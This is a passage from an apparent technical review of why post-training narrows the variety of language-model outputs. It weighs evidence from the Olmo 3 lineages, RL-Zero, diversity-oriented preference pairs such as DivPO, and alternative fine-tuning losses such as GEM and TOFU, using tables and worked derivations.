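| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.058 | 65% | 62% |
| IFEval | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.155 | 95% | 91% |

These shares are mostly higher than those Karouzos and colleagues state, which are 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for MBPP and 83% for IFEval. For MBPP, the two parts may have been swapped in the text, because removing errors accounts for 38% of the loss in the Instruct model. On HumanEval, the Instruct share is about 10%, close to the stated figure of less than 10%. So on five of the six tasks, most of the lost variety was among correct answers.

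The HumanEval figure is less reliable than the others. The pretrained model rarely solved these problems, with an accuracy of 1.6% by one count and 18% by another, so the distance among its correct programs comes from the few problems it solved at least twice. The same selection affects every task to some degree, since a weak model's correct answers come mostly from easy prompts. If easy prompts allow less variety, the comparison understates how varied the pretrained model's correct answers would be on the full set.

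A measure made for code gave different results on two benchmarks. Karouzos and colleagues compared the syntax trees of correct programs, scoring pairs from 0 (the same parts) to 1 (no parts in common), so a higher score means more varied structure. On MBPP, the pretrained model scored 0.93, the final Think model 0.59 and the final Instruct model 0.69. On HumanEval, the pretrained and Instruct models both scored 0.59, and the Think model scored 0.53.

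The abstract also says that Think models keep more variety among correct answers than Instruct models "despite collapsing more in aggregate". The final Think model does keep more of this variety on four of the five tasks in the table, though the margin is tiny except on IFEval. It did not collapse more in aggregate, since it finished with slightly more diversity overall than the Instruct model.

Users gain less from asking a model the same question repeatedly when its correct answers vary little. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each GSM8K problem raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. On HumanEval, the Instruct model was right less often than the Think model on one attempt (81% against 88%), but it solved slightly more problems at least once in 16 attempts (98% against 96%). On TruthfulQA, taking the most common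 answer lowered the accuracy of every final model, because that answer was often the misconception the question was meant to expose.

### Answering without the reasoning

The Think and Instruct models differ in output format as well as training data, and the chain of thought might itself steer a model towards one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the three Think models answer immediately by giving them an empty reasoning block. They report that diversity did not recover on any task at any stage, and conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights.

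Their figures support "no recovery" on 12 of the 15 tasks, but the claim is too strong for the three summarisation tasks. Averaged over the 12, the final Think model retained 39% of the pretrained model's diversity with reasoning and 38% without. In summarisation, removing reasoning doubled embedding distance on Reddit posts from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the pretrained model's 0.353, and raised it on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279. The summaries also got worse. The share that the judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 13% on the Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on the news articles, so the added variety may be mostly bad summaries.

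Accuracy fell on harder problems, by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, while diversity stayed low. On maths, the entailment-based measure of diversity rose, although embedding distance hardly changed. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the rise as a wider range of wrong answers, and distance among correct answers was indeed no higher than before.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) supports the idea that the collapse is in the weights. It proposes restoring selected layers of a fine-tuned model to their pretrained values, and reports that this brings back varied answers while quality stays high. This rules out the output format as the main cause of the collapse. But the data and the objective both act on a model by changing its weights, so the experiment doesn't show which of them was responsible, and it does not justify the abstract's statement that "training data" put the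 collapse there.

The abstract also goes beyond the evidence in claiming that inference-time changes alone cannot fix collapse, since Karouzos and colleagues tested only one such change. They checked the effect of sampling temperature only for the pretrained model, where a temperature of 0.6 lowered embedding distance by 11% compared with the recommended settings. They didn't report how varied the fine-tuned models' outputs become at higher temperatures.

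### What RL-Zero shows

RL-Zero models kept 93% of the pretrained model's diversity on average, but most of them had changed little in any respect. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, much like the pretrained model, whereas the final Instruct model solved 80%. A judge comparing their stories with the pretrained model's preferred them about half the time. A model that has learned little from fine-tuning will naturally keep most of its original variety, so this result doesn't show that SFT and DPO cause collapse and reinforcement learning does not.

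The RL-Zero models that did learn a task differed in how much diversity they kept. The model trained with general rewards beat the pretrained model's answers 77% of the time on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, but kept only 49% of the original diversity, about the same as the final Think model's 46%. The model trained with instruction-following rewards raised accuracy on IFEval from 45% to 60%, while embedding distance rose from 0.349 to 0.397 and distance among correct answers also rose. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model with or without narrowing its outputs, and the reward seems to matter. Karouzos and colleagues propose that specific rewards narrow outputs more, based on the original code-trained model keeping 88% of diversity on average and the instruction-trained one keeping 99%.

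On algebra problems, the maths-trained RL-Zero model and the final Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Distance among correct answers was 0.119 for RL-Zero and 0.055 for Think, and voting over 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 points for Think. Lower accuracy therefore does not explain all of RL-Zero's advantage. However, the two models' accuracies matched only because the researchers had removed the reasoning that Think was trained to use.

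### Whether the data determine the collapse

The lineage with the narrower SFT data finished with slightly more diversity than the other, 38% against 34%, and was ahead on 11 of the 15 tasks. If data determined how much diversity a model ends up with, it should have finished with less. Karouzos and colleagues therefore propose in their discussion that both lineages approach a common floor. Elsewhere they write that data composition "co-varies" with where diversity collapses, which fits their design better than the abstract's "determined".

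The two lineages drew closer together, with the average absolute gap per task shrinking from about 26 points after SFT to 8.5 at the end. Some final gaps were still large. The Think model retained 52% on WildBench against 35% for Instruct, while on GSM8K Instruct retained 45% against 30% for Think. Two lineages are a small basis for a general floor, and other things they had in common may explain the result.

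- They shared a stage of training, because the Instruct model started as the Think model after SFT. DPO may have pushed it back towards answers that it had learned there.
- Their preference data overlapped. The Instruct pairs used the same pool of prompts as the Think pairs, though without reasoning and with some additions. A common final level could therefore be an effect of similar preference data, which would support the importance of data rather than count against it.
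- They shared their objectives, and this is the explanation that Karouzos and colleagues prefer. No model in the study had the same data and a different objective, so nothing tests it.

The recommendation to remove KL penalties "as in RL-Zero" has a related problem, because the last stage of the Think and Instruct lineages had no such penalty either. RL-Zero differs from them because it skipped SFT and DPO.

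The difference after SFT is also hard to attribute to the number of teachers. The two SFT datasets differ in several ways at once:

- Content. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper that reuses Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, lists 302,406 examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 227,579 examples of tool use in the Instruct set. The Think set has 83,054 from WildChat, and a third of it is a single collection of maths problems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does not study output diversity.
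- Format. Think examples contain long reasoning and Instruct examples do not.
- Independence of sources. The three named GPT models come from one company and may answer alike, so the Instruct data may have fewer independent sources than the list suggests.
- Overlap with the tests. Text from the Instruct SFT data covered 30% of the tokens in HumanEval prompts and 26% in WildBench, against 22% and 21% for the Think data. For geometry problems the order was reversed, at 3% and 15%. Karouzos and colleagues found the same patterns on the tasks with little overlap.

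Two lineages trained with the same methods could also have had quite different amounts of training, because Ettinger and colleagues chose settings by test scores. They tried several learning rates for SFT and merged two of the resulting models into the final Think SFT model. For DPO, they searched over learning rate and dataset size.

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity to avoid taking responses from only one or two teachers. This may be good advice, and the Instruct model's recovery during SFT fits it. But the study did not change the number of teachers while holding the rest of the data fixed, and by the end of training the outputs of the model with more teachers were no more varied. It also used models of only one size, whereas Springer and colleagues claim that collapse worsens with scale.

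Comparisons of diversity also depend on the measure used. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that the emotional arcs and types of opening in stories become less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. It argues that lexical and embedding measures pick up only surface variety. Two lineages with the same embedding distance might therefore differ in the range of plots or opinions they produce. Karouzos and colleagues make a similar point about contested questions. On PRISM, they found that the final Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly on average, with an entailment-based score of 1.04, compared with 0.95 for the Instruct model. They could not tell whether the Think model was expressing several points of view or was merely inconsistent.

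### Tests that could separate the causes

In future work, Karouzos and colleagues want to measure the diversity of the reasoning itself, which they deleted before taking their measurements. They also want to intervene directly on data composition and to test whether changing the preference-tuning objective affects the final level of diversity. The same group had already varied that objective in an earlier experiment on domain shift. Finally, they call for tests that identify which demographic or cultural perspectives a model has lost.

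No reply to the study or direct replication of it seems to have appeared by October 2026. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) comes closest, with a new diversity measure and samples from four stages of OLMo 2, the previous generation of the model family. It predicts that diversity falls at SFT and again at DPO, but not whether DPO or reinforcement learning reduces it more. It follows a single lineage, so data and method change together from stage to stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which tracks the recall of information through the same four stages, warns that such comparisons are observational and do not isolate the effect of an objective. The same limitation applies to the Olmo 3 comparison.

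Two recent papers contain parts of a better experiment, although neither measures diversity. *WildTrace* (2026), which studies how to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, trained the Olmo 3 pretrained model directly on the Instruct SFT data for two epochs. Sampling repeated answers from that model would show how varied its output is after training on the Instruct data without training on the Think data. If its answers were much more varied than those of the released Instruct SFT model, the shared starting point would explain part of the common final level of diversity.

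The other paper, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), studied political-party preferences in Llama-3.1-8B and varied the data mixture at each stage separately. It started from three SFT models trained on different mixtures and applied a second round of SFT, DPO or GRPO to each, with eleven mixtures for each method, which gave 99 models. Another 198 models went through three stages. Some models trained on very different mixtures in the last stage ended up with the same preference, so earlier training could matter as much as the most recent data.

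Answering the Olmo 3 question requires a smaller version of this design. A researcher could train the pretrained model on either the Think or the Instruct SFT data, then apply either set of preference pairs with either of two preference objectives. Comparing the resulting eight models would show whether the final diversity depends on the SFT data, the pairs or the objective. The responses would all need the same format, because otherwise changing the dataset would again mean switching from reasoning to direct answers.

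## Varied preference pairs under reverse-KL objectives

In the Olmo 3 comparison, DPO removed 23 points of diversity from the Instruct model, but its training pairs were not designed to preserve diversity. Other pairs might reduce diversity less under the same loss. Researchers have tried pairs that favour unusual answers, pairs that contrast varied lists with repetitive ones, candidates chosen to be dissimilar, and answers from more models.

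### How ordinary pairs narrow the output

People who compare responses tend to prefer typical ones. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which annotators favoured the response to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability, even when both responses were equally correct. A reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would also learn this "typicality bias", and collecting more preference pairs would not remove it.

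Even a slight bias can matter a great deal. Suppose annotators choose between two equally good answers a and b with odds of (q₀(a)/q₀(b))^c in favour of a, where q₀ is the reference policy and c is the strength of the bias. The Bradley–Terry model then gives each answer a reward of c log q₀(y), plus a constant. With this reward, the regularised optimum is, up to rescaling,

q*(y) ∝ q₀(y)^(1 + c/β)

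This has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. If c is 0.1, annotators choose an answer that is twice as likely as its rival only 52% of the time. But if β is also 0.1, the optimum squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the effective number of answers falls from 3.33 to 2.54. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the form of the odds is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

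A single reward also combines the preferences of people who disagree, and with a weak KL penalty the policy can strongly favor the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. The reward difference that fits these choices is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the optimal policy reproduces the 60:40 split. With the same pairs and β = 0.1, it makes A about 58 times as likely as B, so A gets 98% of the probability.

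Developers often use language models as annotators, and the models' preferences could add to the bias. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing when it acts as a judge. The same paper cites a study in which a model judging creative writing preferred a style typical of AI to less predictable human writing.

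*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traces collapse to preference tuning. In that work, SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, the answers to 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning, which may be appropriate for factual questions. The Olmo 3 Think model lost most of its diversity during SFT, so preference tuning is not always the stage that reduces diversity the most.

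### Choosing unusual good answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, set out to make all good answers to a prompt about equally likely. Their method, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss and changes how the pairs are chosen:

1. Sample N answers to a prompt from the model.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Set a threshold ρ, a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Answers within ρ of the highest score form the good set, and answers within ρ of the lowest form the poor set.
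4. Take the most distinctive answer in the good set as the preferred response, and the least distinctive answer in the poor set as the rejected one.
5. Train on these pairs with the usual DPO loss.

At ρ = 0, the method contrasts the best answer with the worst, as DPO commonly does, and at ρ = 50%, every answer belongs to one of the sets. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of distinctiveness: low probability under the model, words that are rare among the other answers, and a language-model judge's choice.

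Here is one pair worked by hand, with invented figures. The prompt asks for a cat's name, and the model gives six answers:

| Answer | Reward | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Milo | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Pesto | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Whiskers | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Cat | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Xq7 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

The scores span 0.8, so with ρ = 30% the good set contains the answers within 0.24 of the highest score (Luna, Milo and Pesto), and the poor set contains those within 0.24 of the lowest (Cat and Xq7). Pesto is the least likely good answer and Cat the most likely poor one, so Pesto becomes the preferred answer in the pair and Cat the rejected one. Ordinary DPO would use Luna as the preferred answer and Xq7 as the rejected one, which makes the most common answer more common and discourages one that the model almost never gives.

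Before training, the model equals the reference policy, so the loss on the pair is 0.69. If training triples Pesto's probability and cuts Cat's to a quarter, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.58. Luna is not in this pair, so its probability changes only indirectly.

The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned. They therefore test whether the pairs can add variety to an assistant model, not whether they can protect a pretrained one. The first task used a single prompt asking for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON, a structured data format. A valid output earned a reward of 1 and any other output 0. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and jobs by the number of valid outputs. "Online" training builds new pairs from the current model at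 every step. The table gives the better DivPO variant for each kind of training:

| Model | Average diversity | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| SFT | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.7% | 97.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The "45.6% more diverse" in the abstract is a difference in percentage points between online DivPO and online DPO, which was the least varied of the trained models. Without online training, the gap between DivPO and DPO was 25 points.

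The starting model's failures inflate its figure, because a smaller set of valid outputs has proportionally fewer repeats. It gave about 1,390 different first names in 4,551 valid outputs, whereas the ordinary DPO model gave about 2,280 in 9,925. The fall from 24.1% to 20.4% is therefore weak evidence of collapse. The online DPO model did collapse, producing only about 1,160 different names in nearly 10,000 valid outputs, while online DivPO produced about 5,190.

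In the second task, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 5,000 training titles and tested the models on 1,000 others. They took 16 lists per test title, so the maximum number of different words was 80. The SFT baseline trained on the highest-scoring answer, and the DPO baseline on the highest and lowest. The DivPO rows use probability as the measure of distinctiveness:

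| Model | Different words | Mean reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.118 | |
| SFT | 22.8 | 0.175 | 83% |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.175 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.165 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.145 | 40% |

The abstract's other headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity, compares ρ = 30% with DPO. The abstract also reports similar win rates, but the win rate at ρ = 30% was 68%, against 84% for DPO. The DivPO model that matched DPO's win rate, trained with ρ = 10%, used only 10% more words. Even that gain is uncertain. Training with ρ = 1% should produce almost the same pairs as DPO, yet it gave five fewer words, so chance or a difference in training settings can evidently change the count by more than the gain at ρ = 10%. The gains at larger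 ρ are too big to explain this way.

DivPO seems to offer a better trade-off between reward and diversity than the alternatives Lanchantin and colleagues tried. At any given reward, its models' outputs were at least as varied as those of the baselines, which included DPO with other values of β and the starting model at other temperatures. On this task, changing the preference pairs worked better than changing the strength of the KL penalty.

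The diversity measures are similar to the criteria used to select the pairs. One counts different words, and another averages −log of the model's probability, which DivPO also uses to pick distinctive answers. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model's 16 lists used 31 different words, with "witness" in 11 lists and "global" in 10. The DivPO model's lists used 58, including "perspicacious" and "amulet", at the same mean reward. The DivPO lists have a wider vocabulary, but nobody measured whether they suggest a wider range of stories.

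In a third task, the starting model wrote one-paragraph stories from the keywords each trained model had supplied. Sixteen stories contained 814 different words when written from DivPO's keywords at ρ = 30%, 708 from DPO's and 766 from the starting model's own. The experiment shows that varied prompts lead to varied wording, but it does not test whether DivPO training would make a model's own stories more varied.

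### Preferring a varied set to a repetitive one

The hallucination-detection study by Li and colleagues (July 2026) pairs a varied list of phrasings (preferred) with a repetitive one (rejected). A language model wrote the preferred list by repeatedly rephrasing the reference answer, given all its earlier versions each time. For the rejected list, it was given only the original answer and told to change it as little as possible. The loss is ordinary DPO with β = 0.1.

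The detector relies on disagreement between samples, so it misses an error that the model repeats in every sample. In one example, a model answered nine times that the Broncos wore orange in Super Bowl 50, although they wore white. After diversity-oriented training, it gave a range of wrong colours, including crimson and black-and-gold.

Li and colleagues scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one. DPO on answer sets raised AUROC in eight of nine model-dataset combinations, for example from 0.778 to 0.816 for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. In that case accuracy hardly changed, from 69.3% to 69.5%, whereas SFT on varied phrasings lowered it to 60.8%.

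These results are little evidence of whether varied pairs protect output diversity under DPO. AUROC depends on the difference in disagreement between right and wrong answers, so both could become more or less varied without changing it. The detailed evidence that disagreement increased comes from the SFT version. There was also no DPO run with ordinary pairs, so the effect of the answer sets can't be separated from the effect of DPO.

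### Deliberately dissimilar candidates

Pairs can teach a preference only if the candidates differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate is secular, annotators cannot express this difference.

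In the paper, about 15,000 people in five countries chose among responses written to express different values, and 21 language models answered the same prompts. People's choices varied widely within each country. The models' English responses nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four independent responses to a prompt at a temperature of 1, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15% of prompts, averaged across models, and at least one expressed survival values, which stress economic and physical security, for 30%.

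Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write all four candidates together and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

To see whether this changed what models learned, they built three preference datasets from the prompts in PRISM. The first used independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better expressed a chosen value. They tested SFT, DPO, GRPO and prompting with examples, without fine-tuning, on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

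With independently sampled candidates, all four methods largely failed to move the model towards the chosen value, even when the candidates came from 21 models. When a single model generated candidates meant to differ from one another, every method improved for every value. For the three fine-tuning methods, the tuned model's win rate against the original rose from near chance to around 70–90%.

The same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the results, which is fine for comparing datasets but makes the absolute win rates less reliable. The experiments also measured steerability rather than output diversity. Each run taught one value, and a model that always gives traditional answers may be as uniform as one that always gives secular ones. Dissimilar candidates strengthen whatever preference is in the labels, so they should make outputs more varied only when the labels conflict or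 favour variety.

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains such disagreement. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, and at least ten people judged the candidates for each of 2,582 prompts. Each person's choices are recorded separately, so a developer does not have to pool them into one reward. The experiments above used the judge's labels instead, so they don't show what a model would learn from these annotations.

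### More models behind the pairs

A cheap way to make preference pairs is to treat a larger model's response as better than a smaller one's, as the Olmo 3 developers did with Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this teaches habits of style. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share p of its responses, and the smaller one in a share s. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when it can't decide, picks the preferred response with accuracy

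1/2 + |p − s|/2

If the larger, preferred model uses bold text 80% of the time and the smaller one 20%, a rule that favors bold text is right for 80% of pairs. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not change this. With many models, the one that uses more bold text is sometimes the preferred source and sometimes the rejected one, so the differences partly cancel, but any habit that the better models share will still be associated with preferred responses.

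Length was one such habit. Responses from Qwen 3 32B were longer than those from Qwen 3 0.6B in 81% of pairs, by a median of 524 characters. Two OLMo 2 models differed little in response length, but a simple classifier using only formatting still separated preferred from rejected answers to maths problems with an AUROC of 83%. For another pair of models, the AUROC was 100%.

Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an existing preference dataset and had nine models write the responses. They sorted these models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always preferred the response from the higher tier. The middle tier therefore supplied both preferred and rejected responses. The table shows the change in average score on seven benchmarks, in percentage points, after DPO on each kind of data:

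| Trained model | Two generators (average of five pairs) | Nine generators | Original data, ranked by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Data from more generators improved the performance of three of the four models, but not to the level reached with judge-ranked data. Most of the gain was on IFEval, where the nine-generator data added between 2 and 9 points. Curci and colleagues did not sample repeated answers or measure output diversity, so "generator diversity" here describes only the data. Weaker shortcuts might leave a model freer to vary its format, but this study can't confirm that.

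### Whether diverse pairs hide a new objective

DivPO uses the same loss as DPO and changes the training data, but if its selection rule rewards unusual answers, it arguably adds a new objective through that data. Lanchantin and colleagues describe quality and diversity as a "dual objective". The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists DivPO's filtering alongside methods that reweight the objective towards unique answers or explicitly reward novelty.

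The objection is strongest for the persona task. Every valid persona has the same reward, so DivPO draws both responses from the valid ones and prefers the rarer. When rarity means low probability, this is typicality bias in reverse. If the preference has strength c, the implied reward is −c log q₀(y), and the optimum is

q*(y) ∝ q₀(y)^(1 − c/β)

When c equals β, all valid answers become equally likely. When c is 2β, two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 swap probabilities, and the output is as narrow as before. GX-Chen and colleagues' modified reward contains a similar correction for the reference policy's preferences, so the same change can be made in either the reward or the preference pairs.

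This may also explain part of the benefit of online training. Pairs built once from the starting model keep favouring the answers that were rare at the start. Online training updates the ranking, so an answer that has become common loses its advantage. Online training raised diversity from 45.0% to 54.1% when DivPO measured rarity by word frequency, but only from 45.7% to 46.3% when it used probability.

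The keyword task is a milder case. For ρ below 50%, the preferred answer always has a higher reward than the rejected one, as Pesto did against Cat, so no pair contradicts the reward model's ranking. The selection still makes distinctiveness a good predictor of the label, much as bold text was for Curci and colleagues. DivPO deliberately creates this kind of correlation, which they treat as a flaw in the data.

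Annotators' preference for typical answers enters the reward through ordinary preference pairs, just as a preference for varied answers enters it through DivPO's pairs, so neither set is neutral. DivPO shows that a loss derived from reverse KL can make outputs more varied, which is evidence against blaming that loss alone for collapse.

The DivPO result is weaker evidence that varied data produces varied output, because its preference pairs are varied and also reward rarity. A control could pair a random good answer with a random poor one from the same sets. The ordinary DPO run on personas is close to this control, because its preferred responses were the model's own valid personas and its rejected ones were invalid outputs. It scored 20.4% against DivPO's 45.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from preferring rare personas.

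## Different objectives on the same data

DivPO changes the preference pairs but keeps the loss. Other researchers have changed the loss on the same data, and their results are the strongest evidence against the claim that data matter more than the objective for output diversity. In SFT, replacing cross-entropy with another loss can halve the overlap between a model's answers, while switching from one common dataset to another barely changes it.

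### Early attributions of collapse

The first studies of collapse compared stages of training. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Kirk and colleagues showed in 2024 that RLHF reduces output diversity relative to SFT. In *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues measured diversity after each step of a controlled fine-tuning pipeline. They separated the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its whole answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. So the stage that looks responsible for collapse may depend on which kind of diversity a researcher measures.

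These comparisons change both the data and the method, because SFT trains on example responses and RLHF on preferences. Later work attributes some of the loss of diversity to the data. In the Olmo 3 Think lineage, SFT removed far more diversity than preference tuning did. *Narrative Flattening* also cites Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who trace the recurring names, settings and professions in model-written stories to preference data rather than to pretraining text.

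Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2023, when they kept the preference pairs and changed the divergence behind DPO. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is q(y) = β q₀(y)/(λ − r(y)), as in the four-answer example. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ − β q₀(y)/q(y), and the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( β q₀(l)/q(l) − β q₀(w)/q(w) )

In ordinary DPO with β = 1, doubling the preferred answer's probability always adds 0.69 to the quantity inside σ, and so does halving the rejected answer's. In the forward-KL version, the first doubling of the preferred answer's probability adds 0.5, and no increase can add more than 1 in total. Halving the rejected answer's probability adds 1, and halving it again adds another 2. Training therefore reduces the loss mainly by making rejected answers less likely. Wang and colleagues found that this version gave more varied answers than ordinary DPO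 but followed the preferences less accurately, and that an intermediate divergence gave a better balance.

### Alternatives to cross-entropy

Most of the evidence from comparisons on the same data concerns SFT. Its losses are easiest to compare by how they change a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. Let y be the next token in the training example and q(a) the model's probability for token a. A cross-entropy training step raises the logit of y in proportion to 1 − q(y) and lowers the logit of every other token a in proportion to q(a).

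Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is correct. Cross-entropy raises the third token's logit by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. They object that this lowers the probability of every alternative, including reasonable ones (such as "tea" when the training example has "coffee"), and continues until the alternatives have no probability left.

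Their method, game-theoretic entropy maximization (GEM), uses a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, s(a) ∝ q(a)^(1/t), where t is a temperature between 0 and 1. The loss is

−log q(y) + Σ s(a) log q(a)

and training treats s as a constant. The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit of a contains q(a), and the derivative of the second contains −q(a), so the two cancel and leave s(a) where cross-entropy has q(a). In the example, with t = 0.7, GEM lowers the three other logits by 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06. The rarest token loses less than before and the most common one loses more.

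Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) prove in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy computed on a sharpened version of the model's distribution. At the optimum, the sharpened distribution matches the data, so the model's own distribution is flatter than the data. If one continuation follows 90% of the time and another 10%, a perfectly trained GEM model with t = 0.7 gives them 82% and 18%. Li, Chen and colleagues show that the same solution minimises reverse KL to the data with an entropy bonus. GEM is therefore "mode-seeking" by derivation, yet it makes models' output more varied than cross-entropy, the "mass-covering" loss, does.

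When the data contain only one possible continuation, GEM and cross-entropy have the same optimum, which gives that continuation all the probability, but GEM approaches it more slowly. If the correct token already has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has 0.1, cross-entropy raises the correct logit by 0.10 and GEM by 0.04. Much of the variety that GEM preserves must therefore come from the pretrained model. Li, Chen and colleagues also found that their GEM model's weights stayed closer to the pretrained weights.

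Focal loss comes from computer vision, where researchers use it to stop easy examples from dominating training. It multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

−(1 − q(y))^γ log q(y)

For a single correct token, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g = (1 − q)^γ − γ q (1 − q)^(γ−1) log q

where q is the probability of the correct token. With γ = 3, g is 1.29 when q is 0.1, 0.38 when q is 0.5, and 0.004 when q is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that the model does not yet predict well, which Klypa and Cherednichenko expected to help it learn the rarer patterns in the data.

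Tempered focal loss (TOFU) multiplies the GEM gradient by g. This factor is computed from the original probabilities because sharpening shrinks small probabilities further, which would put too much weight on the hardest tokens. The paper that introduced TOFU uses t = 0.8 and γ = 3.

The last alternative, λ-PR, which Verine and colleagues proposed in 2025, ignores any token whose probability exceeds a threshold, so training does not push that probability higher. To protect quality, it also gives less weight to tokens that the model assigns very low probability.

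### Five losses, two datasets

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with each loss, for one pass through the data. Three had only been pretrained. The other three probably had some fine-tuning already, which can confound the comparison. One of these, Qwen-3-8B, generated reasoning even when prompted to continue a story, and its stories were slightly less varied before SFT than after.

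The main dataset was Alpaca, about 52,000 instructions with model-written responses. The second was UltraFeedback, from which they kept the highest-rated response to each prompt, leaving 57,400 examples. They sampled ten answers to each of 129 short questions and scored them with Self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score means more variety. A judge model rated quality from 0 to 5. The results for Mistral-12B, one of the pretrained models, were:

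| Loss | Self-BLEU, Alpaca | Quality, Alpaca | Self-BLEU, UltraFeedback | Quality, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.7 | 3.8 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 | 4.2 | 45.1 | 3.8 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 | 27.8 | 3.6 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 | 26.3 | 3.6 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 | 20.9 | 3.5 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

On Alpaca, TOFU removed about three-quarters of the increase in overlap that cross-entropy caused, and lowered quality by 0.2 points. The λ-PR answers overlapped least, but their quality was about half that of the cross-entropy answers and well below that of the pretrained model. Incoherent text counts as diverse by this measure, as the λ-PR score shows.

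Klypa and Cherednichenko repeated the test without λ-PR, with answers of up to 512 tokens instead of 64, and in a Llama model trained without the numerical compression they had used to save memory. Cross-entropy still gave the most overlap and TOFU the least, but the order of focal loss and GEM sometimes reversed. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed, except under λ-PR.

The two datasets also allow a rough comparison between a change of loss and a change of data. These are averages over the six models:

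| Measure | Alpaca, cross-entropy | Alpaca, TOFU | UltraFeedback, cross-entropy | UltraFeedback, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, short questions | 43.6 | 20.9 | 42.7 | 19.9 |
| Self-BLEU, story endings | 23.4 | 12.0 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Distinct answers out of ten, NoveltyBench | 6.6 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 9.1 |

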